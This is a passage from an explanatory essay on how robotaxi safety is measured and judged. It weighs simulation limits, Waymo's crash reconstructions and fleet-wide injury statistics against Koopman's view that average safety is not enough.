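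All of these methods sample only what the simulator contains. Feng and colleagues' simulated traffic can cut in sharply or brake at a bad moment, but it cannot drop a mattress, because the model doesn't include mattresses. If the situations in a simulator account for 90% of the real risk, a perfect estimate of their failure rate still misses the other 10%. The methods also need p(x), the real frequency of each situation, which nobody knows for the rarest kinds. They are good at measuring how a car handles rare combinations of known dangers, but less useful for unseen objects.

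Engineers can also take their scenes from real accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These dangers are real and their frequencies are realistic, but the crashes are ones that people cause, so no such collection would include a car that drags a pedestrian because it is trying to pull over safely.

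### Whether fewer crashes is enough

One response is that a fleet should be judged almost entirely by its total effect on safety. Waymo estimates that its fleet, at its present scale, prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. These prevented crashes go unnoticed, even by the people who would have been hurt, while anyone can film a robotaxi blocking a fire engine. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect the cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he argues that data from millions of miles should count for more than "a single viral video".

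The case for allowing robotaxis that are safe on average is stronger than critics often allow, because the average already includes harm from rare failures, in proportion to how often it occurs. If someone runs into a stopped robotaxi, for example, Waymo counts the crash. A city that kept the cars out until they could handle every odd situation would have more ordinary injuries in the meantime.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that average safety matters but is not enough. He imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children hit on school crossings by speeding cars that ran red lights. He doubts that anybody would call this acceptable. In a milder example, robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrian deaths triple. Total deaths would still fall by more than 40%, to about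 22,600, but the change would harm pedestrians while benefiting passengers.

Koopman therefore proposes several requirements that a fleet must meet separately, so that doing well on one does not make up for failing another. The fleet should be no worse than human drivers on average, should not add substantially to the risk of any identifiable group, and should not behave in ways for which a human driver could lose their licence. With the law professor William Widen, Koopman has also argued that the law should hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human one. A driver who passes a stopped school bus breaks the law even if nobody is hurt and they have had no accidents in twenty years.

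In the published data, injury crashes have fallen more for pedestrians than for any other group outside the car, so there is little evidence that Waymo shifts risk onto them. Koopman's concern about smaller patterns is harder to dismiss. Failures at school buses, floods and emergency scenes each have an identifiable cause that a company could address, but most of them don't add to injury counts until someone is hurt.

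Koopman's approach also has problems. If researchers divide road users into enough groups, the cars will look worse for some group by chance. Among 100 groups with no real difference, about five will show a "significant" one at the usual 95% level. Refusing to let benefits offset failures can also lead to many more deaths. In the school-crossing example, banning the cars would bring back 30,000 deaths a year. Koopman would presumably answer that a company can slow its cars near schools without taking them off the road, and in most real cases that seems right. The two views conflict only when a company cannot fix or avoid a failure and its fleet is still safer overall.

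Koopman also wants to count deaths per person instead of per mile, because cheap robotaxis may draw people out of buses and add traffic. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. This figure understates Waymo's case, because at 18% of the human injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced to do that.

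### How well people handle rare cases

Human drivers also encounter mattresses, floods and burst water mains. Most have never practised for these situations, and they usually slow down and go round. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would drive for about 7,000 years per death. The human average is therefore a high standard for a robot to match.

The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A robotaxi is none of these, so its steady attention in ordinary traffic can make it much safer than the average, even if an alert person would do better in a strange scene. Teoh and colleagues draw a related distinction between how people drive and how well a person could drive. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare robot and human crash rates in unusual scenes alone, and nobody has published those figures.

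Waymo has made a stricter comparison in simulation, using a model of a driver who is sober and already watching the danger. Koopman considers the model too simple because the modelled driver reacts only once a conflict is visible. A careful driver who sees a football roll out between parked cars starts braking before a child appears.
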